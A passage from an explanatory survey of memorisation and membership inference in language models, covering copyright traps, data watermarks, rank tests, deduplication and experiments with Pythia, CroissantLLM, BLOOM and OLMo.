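The developers also saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, or about every 75 billion tokens. For traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose smoothly across checkpoints and was still rising at the end of training. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the model saw the copies at an even pace, and each later checkpoint had trained on more of them. The curve therefore shows memorisation increasing with repetition, but it cannot show how quickly the effect of a single copy fades or whether late copies count for more than early ones.

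### Perplexity

Less predictable traps were easier to detect. Among 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 in the most predictable of ten bands to about 0.8 in the least predictable. Each band contains only 50 traps, so any one AUC could be off by about 0.1, but the correlation between unpredictability and AUC across the bands was 0.715 (p = 0.02).

The usual explanation is that improbable tokens cause larger prediction errors and therefore larger parameter updates. Another possibility is that the web already contained near-copies of the predictable traps. One of the 50-token traps begins "If you or someone you know has been charged with a crime", which could have come from many law firms' websites. If CroissantLLM had trained on similar pages, it would already have predicted both the traps and the controls in that band well, so inserting the traps would have had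 less effect.

Long, unusual traps are easier to detect. However, unusual text is harder for a model to reproduce word for word, as an experiment with news passages in Pythia's training data illustrates. The most detectable traps were also less readable, with much higher perplexity than ordinary passages from the books.

Perplexity also complicates studies of text that was already in a corpus. Meeus and colleagues collected 100-token sequences that occur between 6 and 1,024 times in The Pile, and found that the more frequent ones tended to have lower perplexity. They infer that frequent sequences are also easier to memorise. In their trap experiments, however, predictable text was harder to detect with membership inference. A study that compares rare and frequent sequences could therefore underestimate the effect of repetition on detection. It could also overestimate the effect on extraction,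 because a model can often complete predictable text without having memorised it. Some of the low perplexity may itself result from memorisation, since sequences that are common in The Pile are probably common in other corpora too.

### Getting past deduplication

Deduplication can remove a trap that needs 1,000 identical copies. Many developers delete exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, and the only traps that worked in CroissantLLM without added context were at least that long. Meeus and colleagues replied that most deduplication compares whole documents and leaves repeats within a document alone, while removing repeated passages takes a lot of compute and can hurt performance on some tasks. AI2's filter for Olmo 3 removes repeats of 500 bytes or more, so it might miss the 100-token traps that Meeus and colleagues print as examples, which are roughly 360 to 410 characters long.

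The other obstacle is that human readers would see the traps, and novelists will not accept a garbled paragraph repeated 1,000 times in their books. Meeus and colleagues suggest that online publishers could hide a trap in the code of their web pages, where a program collecting text would find it but readers would not. They put one in an invisible page element and confirmed that a standard web crawler picked it up. Brogan and Ralton give the example of hiding a single trap across all of the BBC's travel articles. This would also put the copies in separate documents, where each might add more to memorisation than it does in a book crowded with copies. A developer who knows about the method could search for hidden text and remove it.

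Three of the same researchers later worked on the deduplication problem, and conceded that common filters would easily remove the original traps. Their solution was to vary the copies of each trap. Shilov and colleagues generated 200 traps of 100 tokens with LLaMA-2 7B and gave each a 50% chance of being inserted. Each inserted trap appeared ten times in one book, once exactly and nine times with some tokens replaced, usually with plausible alternatives and at different positions in each copy. They then trained finished models further on the altered books for a single pass and tested for the exact version. The table gives the results of the ratio test for GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI.

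| Tokens replaced in each near-copy | AUC | Value of a near-copy, in exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.612 | 0 |

In an earlier run of the experiment, replacing four tokens per copy had lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.87.

To calculate the last column, Shilov and colleagues also trained models with one, two, three and more exact copies of each trap and recorded the AUC for each number. They used these results to find how many exact copies would give the same AUC as a given set of near-copies. In one run, the set with ten replacements matched the AUC of 6.36 exact copies. Every set includes one exact copy, so the nine near-copies were together equivalent to 5.36 exact copies, or 0.60 each.

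This column is a better guide than the AUC, which changes little when it is close to 1. Five replacements lower the AUC by only 0.02 but reduce a near-copy's value by more than a fifth, so a designer would need over a quarter more copies to compensate.

Replacing a few tokens in each copy of a trap can let it escape filters that look for exact repeats. Five evenly spaced replacements leave no unbroken run of more than 16 original tokens, so even a filter that removed repeats of 20 tokens would miss the trap if the replacements varied between copies. Shilov and colleagues found that the positions of the replacements made little difference to memorisation, so spacing them evenly should barely reduce it.

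These experiments were a form of fine-tuning, and the high AUCs do not carry over to pretraining. The books came to 8.8 million tokens, so each trap recurred about once per 900,000 tokens, compared with once per 1.5 billion tokens on average for a trap with 1,000 copies in CroissantLLM. The AUC also depended heavily on the learning rate and model size. GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters reached only 0.61 with ten exact copies. By contrast, the value of a near-copy relative to an exact one was nearly the same under three different tests and several learning rates, and similar across models from Google, Microsoft and Meta. It is therefore reasonable to expect varied traps to work in pretraining wherever identical ones do, although Shilov and colleagues did not train a model from scratch to check.

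### What near-copies mean for counting

Shilov and colleagues call this behaviour mosaic memory, because the model pieces together one text from overlapping fragments. The fragments need not be contiguous. When they cut the trap into stretches of 20 tokens and put ten random tokens between them, each altered copy was equivalent to 0.70 of an exact copy. Scattering the same stretches separately through the training data gave 0.48, so the model had evidently learned some of the connections across the gaps. Order mattered more than contiguity, since shuffling pieces of the trap until a tenth of all token pairs had swapped order cut the value to about 0.53.

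Shared meaning contributed surprisingly little to memorisation. Paraphrases written by three language models contributed between 0.13 and 0.34 as much as an exact copy, and those that kept more of the original wording contributed more. Copies with 15 of their 100 tokens replaced by random ones contributed 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases, even though the replacements often made the text nonsensical. The models tested for memorisation had at most 2.7 billion parameters, and Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that larger models trained from scratch may rely more on meaning.

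In SlimPajama, close near-copies nearly triple the effective number of copies of a common passage, and looser ones increase it further. A sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average over 20,000 near-copies at an edit distance of up to 50. If each near-copy had 0.2 times the effect of an exact copy and the effects added up, they would contribute as much as 4,000 exact copies. Many come from templates, such as the Wikipedia articles on French communes, which repeat the same sentences with the name and a few details changed. A study that attributes all of the resulting memorisation to the 1,000 exact copies will overestimate the effect of each one several times over.

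Deduplicating the corpus first does not solve the problem. Shilov and colleagues estimate that a filter for exact repeats of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 near-copies per sequence at an edit distance of up to 20. Confidential material can pass through such a filter too. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) gives the example of colleagues who ask a chatbot to improve an email, some slides and talking points about one secret project. If the provider trains on these requests, a filter for exact copies will keep all of them.

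Cooper and colleagues argue that a text counts as part of the training data if the data contains a version within some small edit distance of it, even if the exact wording never occurs. By that rule, a held-out page with a near-copy in the corpus is not a valid control, because the model has in effect trained on it. Freshly generated traps mostly avoid this problem, but the blandest ones may closely resemble existing text, so a designer who uses them should search the corpus for near-copies before training.

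## Data watermarks tested against random alternatives

Meeus and colleagues detected their traps by comparing 500 of them with 500 controls. But a publisher usually has one collection of documents and wants to know whether a particular model trained on it. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) designed a test for this situation in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*. The test suits a news site or forum, because a developer who copies such a site will probably take either many of its documents or none.

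### The rank test

The publisher draws one mark at random from a large set, keeps the choice secret, adds the mark to every document in the collection and puts the documents online. Later, a tester measures a model's loss on that mark and on many unpublished marks drawn the same way. If the model never trained on the collection, the published mark is one more random draw, and the loss on it should look like the losses on the others.

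Suppose the published mark is "k7Rq#x2Vd!" and the tester draws another 999 strings. The model's average loss per token is 4.4 on the published mark and between 4.6 and 5.4 on the alternatives. The published mark therefore ranks first of 1,000. Without training on the mark, it had the same chance of landing in any of the 1,000 places, so

p = rank / number of marks compared = 1 / 1,000 = 0.001

If 49 of the alternatives had scored a lower loss, the mark would have ranked 50th of 1,000, with a p-value of 0.05. The p-value expresses the exposure score on a different scale, by the formula p = 2^(−exposure), so ranking first of 1,000 gives an exposure of about 10 bits.

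The p-value is valid as long as the random draw could affect the model only through training on the marked documents. Some marks are easier for the model to predict than others, but this doesn't bias the test because the publisher was no more likely than the tester to draw an easy one.

A tester with 999 alternatives can never get a p-value below 0.001, however well the model has memorised the mark. Wei and colleagues therefore measure the strength of a mark with a Z-score, its distance from the alternatives in standard deviations:

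Z = (loss on the mark − average loss on the alternatives) / standard deviation of the alternatives' losses

If the alternatives in the example average 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.12, Z is −0.6 / 0.12 = −5. If the losses follow a bell curve, as they roughly did, a Z-score of −2 corresponds to a false-positive rate below 5%. Wei and colleagues consider −4 strong enough for most cases of testing many watermarks or models.

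### Random strings and look-alike letters

The simpler watermark is a string of random characters at the end of each document. A publisher could hide the string in a web page's code, like a copyright trap.

The other mark replaces Latin letters with characters from other alphabets that look the same on screen but have different Unicode numbers, such as the Cyrillic "а", so it is invisible even in the displayed text. Wei and colleagues listed 28 substitutions that look identical in two common fonts. These substitutions change how software splits the text into tokens. The word "have" is normally a single token for GPT-2, but with look-alikes it becomes three or four rare tokens.

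In the global version of this mark, the publisher randomly decides whether to replace each of the 28 letters and applies those decisions throughout the collection, which allows 2²⁸, or about 268 million, different marks. In the word-level version, the publisher makes these decisions separately for each distinct word. A word has on average 2.5 replaceable letters, and a collection of 256 documents contained about 118,000 distinct words, so the mark consists of about 295,000 random choices. To test for either version, Wei and colleagues compared the average loss on the last 512 tokens of the collection with the loss on the same passage under other random substitutions.

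Researchers who train the model themselves can use marks that no publisher could add. For example, *Train Once, Answer All* adds Gaussian noise to a model's internal representation of its input.

### Number of documents, length and scale

Most of the experiments used models with 70 million parameters, trained in a single pass on 100 million tokens from The Pile. Marking more documents lowered the loss on the watermark quickly at first, but only marginally beyond 200 documents.

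A longer mark also helps because the loss is averaged over the mark's tokens, and an average over more tokens varies less from one random string to the next. If the token losses are independent, the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the length. Going from 20 characters to 80 would then halve the standard deviation and turn a Z-score of −5 into −10, even if the model memorised each character no better. Once a publisher has marked enough documents, the mark's length limits detection. Marks made of rarer tokens were also stronger, which fits the finding that unpredictable copyright traps were easier to detect.

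The word-level Unicode mark was the stronger of the two, about as strong as a random string of 20 characters. Unlike random strings, it became harder to detect when several publishers marked their own collections this way. Most words have only a few look-alike spellings, so the alternative spellings in one publisher's test had already appeared in another's documents, which lowered the model's loss on them too. This weakens the test but should not cause false positives, because the publishers drew their spellings independently.

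Wei and colleagues then kept an 80-character mark in 256 documents while increasing the training data to as much as 12 billion tokens. As the data grew, detection weakened in the 70-million-parameter model, but the loss on the mark barely changed in a 410-million-parameter model. Even in the largest corpus, though, the mark appeared about once per 47 million tokens, roughly 30 times as often as the most repeated traps in CroissantLLM.

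### Hashes in BLOOM's training data

Wei and colleagues used hashes to get evidence from a large model. A hash is a fixed-length string that a program computes from a file or other input, and it looks like a random sequence of digits and the letters a to f. Programmers often paste hashes into questions and error reports, so hashes occur naturally in training data, and anyone can generate random strings of the same form for comparison.

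BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, trained once on a corpus of 341 billion tokens, most of which is public, and then on 25 billion repeated tokens. Wei and colleagues took the 50 most frequent hashes of each length (32, 64 and 128 characters) from the corpus's Stack Exchange section and discarded strings that were probably not hashes, such as rows of zeros. They counted exact matches in the corpus and compared BLOOM's loss on each hash with its loss on random alternatives.

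They estimate that robust detection, with a Z-score of −2 or lower, requires at least 90 occurrences, or about one per 4 billion tokens. Length also mattered. Some 128-character hashes had Z-scores below −10 with as few as 12 occurrences, whereas 32-character hashes gave strong results only above 100. Two long hashes had many occurrences but weak scores. Inspection showed that their copies were concentrated in a single document, so they appeared in far fewer training steps than would be expected from their counts.

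The figure of 90 is specific to this model. Wei and colleagues estimated it from a scatter plot of at most 150 hashes, and their counts may miss copies in the non-public parts of the corpus. In the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM, only the most frequent hashes were detectable. The larger BLOOM was also unusually favourable for detection because it had only about two training tokens per parameter, compared with about 50 for the smaller BLOOM and about 2,300 for CroissantLLM. Wei and colleagues expected watermarks to stay detectable because models were growing faster than their training data, but developers have since trained small models on far more text.

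A publisher can also test many strings together instead of relying on one frequent string. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, collected hashes, cryptocurrency addresses and similar strings from the training data of three Pythia models and OLMo 7B. For each test they took 100 of these identifiers and generated 127 alternatives to each. A classifier combined several membership scores into one ranking, and a statistical test checked whether the true identifiers were spread evenly through the ranks, as they would be if the model had not been trained on them. The p-value was at most 0.0031 in all 31 comparisons using data from the training sets, and at least 0.066 in the seven using data from outside them.

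The Pythia results are easier to believe than the OLMo ones. In Pythia 12B, loss alone separated real identifiers from generated ones in the GitHub data with an AUC of 0.72. In OLMo 7B, none of the six individual scores had an average AUC above 0.51 on the training data, no better than on data from outside the training set. The very low p-values for OLMo therefore depend entirely on how the classifier combined the scores.

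### Why most membership tests cannot bound their false positives

Zhang and colleagues argue that randomly drawn marks can prove a model was trained on a document, which membership inference on ordinary text cannot do. They have in mind a court case in which a writer accuses a developer of training on an article. The writer has to show that the test rarely gives false positives. Strictly, this means measuring how often the test would flag the article in models trained without it, but an outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data and can't afford to retrain a large model many times.

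Membership tests usually estimate their false-positive rate from other texts that the model did not train on. Zhang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which this fails badly. Because of randomness in training, a model that was not trained on a particular article still gives it a low loss half the time, but always gives the comparison texts a high loss. The estimated false-positive rate is then zero, while the true rate is 50%.

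Better-matched comparison texts do not solve the problem. One earlier proposal compares arXiv papers from the month before a model's data cutoff with papers from the month after. Simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart, but the method only works for papers from around the cutoff. If the developer downloaded arXiv a year before the cutoff, neither group would be in the training data. Another proposal compares a published article with its unpublished drafts, but final versions differ systematically from drafts, and publication affects what other people write, as in the Harry Potter example.

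A randomly drawn mark avoids these problems. As with the news site's nine-digit identifier, if a publisher draws a mark at random from N possibilities, a model that did not train on it will rank it in the top k with probability at most k/N, because only k marks can rank that high. This bound already includes the chance that the publisher draws a string the model happens to rank highly.

### Do the premises hold?

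Researchers can retrain open models for comparison, but not commercial ones. Banaei and colleagues had a second run of OLMo 2 1B's final training stage that differed only in the inserted documents, but their prespecified test still caught only 3.8% of documents at a 1% false-positive rate. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many comparison models of up to a billion parameters and reported AUCs below 0.7 in practical settings. Retraining can give a sound estimate of the false-positive rate, but the test may still miss most documents.

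There is good evidence that poorly matched comparison texts cause false positives, in which a test wrongly indicates that a model trained on a text. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, examined dataset inference, which pools membership scores over a set of texts and compares them with those of a held-out set. On Pythia, with held-out text from the same sources as the training text, the method produced no false positives in 16 tests. On OLMo 2, they used a benchmark's test questions as the held-out set for its training questions. The method flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP in all three model sizes, although they report that OLMo 2 had not trained on either. With their threshold of p < 0.1, chance alone would rarely produce six false positives out of six.

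*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes synthetic held-out text as a remedy, after finding differences even between training posts and randomly held-out posts by the same blogger. Zarzecki and colleagues found that this method needs a lot of data. With 2,000 documents per set, a classifier using only the text could tell real passages from synthetic ones with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, and the method was correct in 12 of 32 cases. With generators trained on nearly all the available text, the AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the number of correct results rose to 23.

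Random marks have a similar requirement, since the alternatives must come from exactly the same generator as the true mark. To test the effect of breaking this rule, Rossi and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 1B on real identifiers, then generated alternatives with upper and lower case swapped. For identifiers that the model had never trained on, the p-value fell from 0.98 to about 10⁻⁵⁴, which would be taken as overwhelming evidence that it had. Alternatives with a length that was off by one character had a much smaller effect (p = 0.34). A publisher can avoid this problem by keeping the program that generated the mark.

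The remaining premise is that the randomly chosen watermark reaches the model only through the marked documents. The identifier string in BIG-bench shows how this can fail. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that other benchmarks included the string in their own identifiers, that it appeared in blog posts, and that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce it. This proves that the string was in their training data, but they could have learned it without training on any BIG-bench task. A secret string in a page's code is much less likely to spread this way, though a mirror site could copy the whole page. The rank test would then correctly show that the model trained on the watermark, but not where the developer got it.

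### Invented facts as marks

A developer who wants to hide the use of copied documents can look for strange strings and delete them. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, replaced the random string with a random fact in ordinary prose. Their main example is a dish called Heritage Pie. A language model invented the name and listed 50 candidates for each of four attributes. The researchers drew one from each list, so the pie comes from Argentina and contains pheasant, okra and papaya. Another model then wrote many different documents about the dish.

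Cui and colleagues used the same test, comparing the model's loss on the true description with its loss on 1,000 versions with other randomly drawn attributes, such as a Heritage Pie from France with turkey. The test remains valid even if the model associates pies with France more than with Argentina, because the random draw could have picked either country. With only one attribute, there are 50 possible marks, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.02, but with four there are 6.25 million combinations. Descriptions with more attributes also gave stronger Z-scores in the experiments.

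Cui and colleagues compared how well different kinds of marks survive filtering. They put each kind into 10 million tokens of web text and applied two standard deduplication filters, one for exact repeats and one for similar documents. They also designed a third filter to imitate a developer looking for marks. It counts how often each short sequence of words occurs and uses a language model to measure how surprising the sequence is.

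| Filter | Random strings, 10 characters | One passage repeated, 100 tokens | Invented facts, varied wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats | Survive | About half removed | Survive |
| Similar documents | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Frequency and surprise | Detected | Detected | Survive |

A random string repeated many times is both frequent and very surprising, which is rare in normal text, so a simple classifier can pick it out. The invented facts are written in ordinary sentences and worded differently in each document. The longest repeated phrase, "The Heritage Pie is a", occurred five times. A filter that removed sequences like these would also discard much of the normal text.

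Routine filters left the random strings in this comparison in place only because the strings were so short. The 80-character marks that worked well for Wei and colleagues are probably longer than 50 tokens, so a filter that removes exact 50-token repeats would delete them. Cui and colleagues removed non-English characters from their text as basic cleaning, which would also remove Unicode marks made of Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes. Not all developers do this. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reproduced several cleaning procedures, and all but one left invisible Unicode characters in place, although the procedures might treat look-alike letters differently.

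The third filter was also not designed to find invented facts. A developer might catch them by searching for names that occur in hundreds of documents from one website and nowhere else. Varied wording also produced weaker marks than identical copies when there were few documents. Other people can repeat a fluent claim more easily than a random string, which could break the link between the mark and the collection. Cui and colleagues suggest hiding the text from human visitors, as with random strings.

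### Asking the model directly

Many commercial models return text but not the probabilities that the rank test needs. Without those probabilities, a random string is hard to test for, but anyone can test for an invented fact by asking a question, such as where Heritage Pie comes from. Cui and colleagues continued the pretraining of OLMo-7B on text that included the invented facts, then trained it to answer unrelated trivia questions. They asked about each attribute 100 times with different random seeds. On average, 76.5% of the answers contained the right attribute.

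For the comparison, they graded the same answers against randomly drawn combinations of attributes, as if those were correct. The true combination had a Z-score of 15.78 (positive here because higher accuracy means better memory). With 6.25 million possible combinations, the p-value cannot be lower than one in 6.25 million, though a value that low would be very strong evidence. Assuming a bell curve would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁶, but that figure would be meaningless because most random combinations score close to zero, so the distribution is nothing like a bell curve.

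The trivia training did little to erase the facts. The Z-score based on loss was −5.4 before it and −4.6 after.

None of these experiments approached the scale of a real pretraining run. Cui and colleagues trained models with 160 million to a billion parameters from scratch on 100 million tokens, or up to a billion tokens for the smallest model. For that model, 256 documents were enough for a significant result with 100 million tokens, and the watermark weakened as the data grew. OLMo-7B had already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens before the facts were added, in 1,000 documents mixed into another 100 million tokens. A document about Heritage Pie therefore appeared about once per 100,000 tokens, roughly 40,000 times as often as a hash with 90 occurrences in BLOOM's corpus.

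## News passages repeated in Pythia's training data

Copyright traps and data watermarks can reveal that a model was trained on a text, but not whether the model will reproduce the text. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tested this in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by inserting new passages into the training data of Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI.

Pythia suits such experiments because so much of its training is public. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and were all trained on the same data in the same order. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 154 checkpoints of each model and software that reconstructs the exact contents of every batch. A researcher can therefore restart training partway through and change only a few passages.

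### Two runs from one checkpoint

Huang and colleagues continued training from the same checkpoint twice. The control model trained on the original data, and the treatment model trained on the same data with a new passage replacing an ordinary training example at fixed intervals. The control serves as a counterfactual model, and training it takes far less compute than a second pretraining run.

Loading a checkpoint is not enough to resume training properly. Pythia's training program used a version of Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every parameter. One tracks recent gradients, which give the direction and size of the change that each batch calls for, and the other tracks their squares. Each parameter moves by roughly

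learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

The public checkpoints do not include these averages. If training resumes without them, the averages after the first batch reflect that batch alone. The fraction is then +1 or −1, so every parameter moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. Later in training, gradients from different batches partly cancel in the first average, so the usual step is much smaller. A passage in the first batch would have far too much influence. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues first trained a checkpoint on a million examples and started their experiments with the resulting averages.

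The 256-token passages came from 100 documents that appeared after 2020, the cutoff for Pythia's training corpus, The Pile. The documents included BBC news stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific papers, quotations from novels and code in three new programming languages. A recent document can still quote an old one, so the researchers also searched The Pile for overlaps. Their main tool stores compressed fingerprints of 50-character stretches. It never misses a match but sometimes reports a false one, so they checked its reports with a second search tool. No passage shared a stretch of more than 50 characters with The Pile.

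They also made a version of each passage with its tokens in random order. Comparing the two versions shows how far memorisation depends on the grammar and meaning that help a model guess the next word.

To measure memorisation, the researchers prompted the model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from a passage. The model then wrote 64 more tokens, choosing the most probable token at each step, and the researchers counted how many matched the passage before the first mismatch. A passage's score is its longest match from any prompt. They excluded prompts that contained the first eight tokens of the continuation, because the model could have copied those tokens from the prompt.

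This measure can overstate memorisation. A 256-token passage yields up to about 900 prompts, so a model may match a few tokens on at least one of them even if it never trained on the passage.

### After one exposure

For the single-exposure test, Huang and colleagues took the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models at step 80,000, put one passage in the first batch and trained for another 200 steps. They repeated this for 16 passages and their shuffled versions. With 128 examples per batch, the larger model at its best reproduced an average of about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage. For shuffled passages, the average was about 5 tokens in both models and at every batch size.

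Matches for ordinary passages were longer with smaller batches, where the passage contributes more to the update. In this test, the passage was one of 128 examples of equal length. A real Pythia batch has 1,024 examples of 2,048 tokens each, and the same passage would make up about 1/9,400 of those tokens.

Other choices also made memorisation more likely. The learning rate was about twice its real value at that point in training, and the researchers did not rebuild Adam's averages for this test, so the first batch had an unusually large effect. So did the next few batches, which may have overwritten some of what the model had learned from the passage. On balance, 12 tokens is probably more than a model of this size would reproduce after one exposure in ordinary pretraining. One exposure can still measurably raise a text's probability, as it did in an experiment during OLMo 2's mid-training.

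### Repeated copies

Huang and colleagues next inserted one copy of each passage per 50,000 or per 10,000 training examples. They used the 160-million- and 2.8-billion-parameter models at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 of about 143,000. They tested the smaller model after 40 copies and the larger one after 20.

Later checkpoints reproduced longer stretches of the ordinary passages at both rates. Checkpoints of the same size can be compared soundly because they all trained on the same new data, with the same learning rate and the same rebuilt averages. With one copy per 10,000 examples, the 160-million-parameter model from step 80,000 reproduced about 50 tokens on average.

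The larger model also reproduced more than the smaller one, despite training on half as many copies, but this comparison is less well controlled. The larger model used batches of 40 examples and the smaller one batches of 128, so each copy was about three times as large a share of its batch in the larger model. However, the larger model's learning rate was only about a quarter as high.

The advantage of later checkpoints seems to conflict with *Pythia*, in which Biderman and colleagues found that a sequence's position in the training order did not affect its chance of being memorised. However, in real pretraining the learning rate falls as the model improves, and the two effects may roughly cancel. Huang and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, which isolates the effect of the model's quality. Also, most sequences that Pythia memorised had many copies in the training data, so the position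 of any one copy probably matters little.

Huang and colleagues based their injection rates on how often memorised sequences occur in The Pile, counted per example of 2,048 tokens. They then trained on examples of 256 tokens, so each passage recurred eight times as often per token as their estimate implied. Even at the lower injection rate, a passage recurred every 12.8 million tokens, more than 100 times as often as the most repeated traps in CroissantLLM.

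The models reproduced less of the shuffled passages than of the unshuffled ones, except for the 2.8-billion-parameter model from step 10,000. The gap was narrower at the higher injection rate. Later checkpoints reproduced longer stretches of shuffled text too. A better grasp of grammar cannot explain this, so they must also be better at storing arbitrary strings. Huang and colleagues suggest that models may learn this from web addresses, identifiers and other random-looking text in the training data.

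### Sequences that only seem memorised after one exposure

These results seem to conflict with reports of models reproducing long sequences that occur only once in their training data. Huang and colleagues sampled 2,500 sequences from The Pile that the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce. They estimated that 94% of these sequences occur at least once per 5 million training examples, or about 20 times in the whole corpus. They read the remaining 6% and found four explanations for why the model could reproduce them.

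| Type | Share | Why the model can produce the text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The text follows a fixed pattern, and the prompt usually supplies the part that varies | Program code that defines a "get" function and then the matching "set" function |
| Variation | 21% | Other copies differ in spacing, punctuation or wording, so an exact count misses them | A psalm with verse numbers in the text |
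| Induction | 17% | The text repeats itself or continues a numerical pattern | Rows of numbers that increase by one from row to row |
| Composition | 8% | The text combines common phrases by a rule that the prompt makes clear | A list of enzymes with their abbreviations and older names |

Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes a prompt that gives the abbreviation and full name of one enzyme, followed by its older abbreviation, SGOT. The model writes out what SGOT stands for, then gives the same details for a second enzyme. This sequence occurs once in the training data, but a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on it could already produce it.

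Using an earlier checkpoint in place of a model trained without the sequence saves compute, but it doesn't rule out that the model worked the text out from general patterns or memorised near-copies earlier in training. The model almost certainly memorised the psalm from such near-copies rather than from a single exposure.

An experiment in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* helps separate these explanations. The researchers trained models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete from the first half. They then deleted all exact copies of these sequences from the data and trained new models, which still completed about 40% of them. When the researchers also deleted text that partly overlapped with the sequences, the share fell to about 1%. Most of the remaining completions therefore depended on overlapping text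 rather than on general patterns alone.

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, are more open to the idea that models memorise rare text. They sorted the sequences that Pythia models reproduce into three categories:

- Recitation: sequences with six or more copies in the training data.
- Reconstruction: sequences that follow a repeating or incrementing pattern.
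- Recollection: everything else.

Recollection made up 4.5% of the memorised sequences in the 70-million-parameter model and 11.3% in the 12-billion-parameter model. Prashanth and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models memorise rarer text. But their definition of reconstruction covers only two simple patterns, so many of the templates and compositions that Huang and colleagues describe would count as recollection. Much of the recollected prose was legal or religious, and such texts often exist in many slightly different versions.

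In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier looked for these categories inside Pythia by training classifiers on the models' attention weights, which indicate how much a model draws on each earlier token. The classifiers often confused recollection with the other categories, but did much better with a simpler division between text that a model can largely guess from the prompt and text that it has to recall.

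Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorisation after a few exposures may be an illusion. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that recalling a rare text involves no distinctive pattern of attention. A model could memorise a text after three exposures and still recall it in the same way as a text with a thousand copies in the training data.

### Easier to detect, harder to reproduce

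In CroissantLLM, garbled copyright traps were easier to detect than bland ones, but Pythia models reproduced less of the shuffled passages than of ordinary ones. These findings are compatible because detection depends on how much training raises a text's probability, while reproduction requires the correct token to be the model's most probable prediction many times in a row.

Suppose training raises a typical token's probability from 0.3 to 0.6 in an ordinary passage and from 0.0001 to 0.01 in a shuffled one. The token's log-probability rises by 0.7 in the ordinary passage and by 4.6 in the shuffled one, so a test that compares the model with a control would detect the shuffled passage far more easily. But a token with a probability of 0.6 is always the model's top prediction, while one with a probability of 0.01 almost never is.

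Huang and colleagues also found that when models memorised shuffled passages, the perplexity of those passages fell faster during training than that of ordinary ones.

Ordinary passages also require less memorisation. Huang and colleagues examined 2,000 tokens from sequences, some of them shuffled, that the 160-million-parameter treatment models had memorised. The control model, which was not trained on these sequences, could predict about a quarter of the tokens.

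The researchers also replaced parts of a model's internal state with the corresponding parts from unrelated text, to see which reproduced tokens would change. One test used the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book, which ends with "thank you very much". Whether the model wrote "thank" depended on the earlier mention of Mr and Mrs Dursley, but "much" depended only on "thank" and "very". A model that remembers the start of a phrase can often complete it from general knowledge of English. That knowledge helps very little with a shuffled passage, so the match ends at the first token the model has forgotten.

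The tokens that a model predicts incorrectly can be the best evidence that it was trained on a text. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) designed a test that uses only these tokens. It compares their log-probabilities before and after fine-tuning and divides the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, the test identified 66.3% of the training texts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method.

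They tested only fine-tuned models, but Hayes and colleagues studied pretrained models and found no correlation between the success of membership inference and the success of extraction. Unpredictable traps in a book therefore give a poor estimate of how much of the book itself the model could reproduce.

### How memorisation develops during training

Huang and colleagues compared only three checkpoints in their repetition experiments. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from nearly all of Pythia's training, in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they selected 32 recited sequences, 32 recollected sequences and 64 controls that the finished model could not reproduce.

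At each checkpoint, Eichin and colleagues simulated a training step on a batch that included these sequences. They then calculated how each part of the update changed the loss on a given sequence:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of the update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on the sequence responds to changes in the parameters. Alignment ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive if the update makes the sequence easier to predict, zero if it has no effect and negative if it makes the sequence harder to predict. Eichin and colleagues also lacked Adam's averages, so they estimated the average squared gradient from other training text and left out the average gradient, which could bias the results.

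In the 1-billion-parameter model, memorised sequences aligned more closely than controls with the updates from their own copies. Alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for controls. Updates from the rest of the training data tended to erase the recited sequences but had little effect on the recollected ones. Huang and colleagues found that memorisation requires repetition, and these results suggest that later copies also repair what other training data has overwritten.

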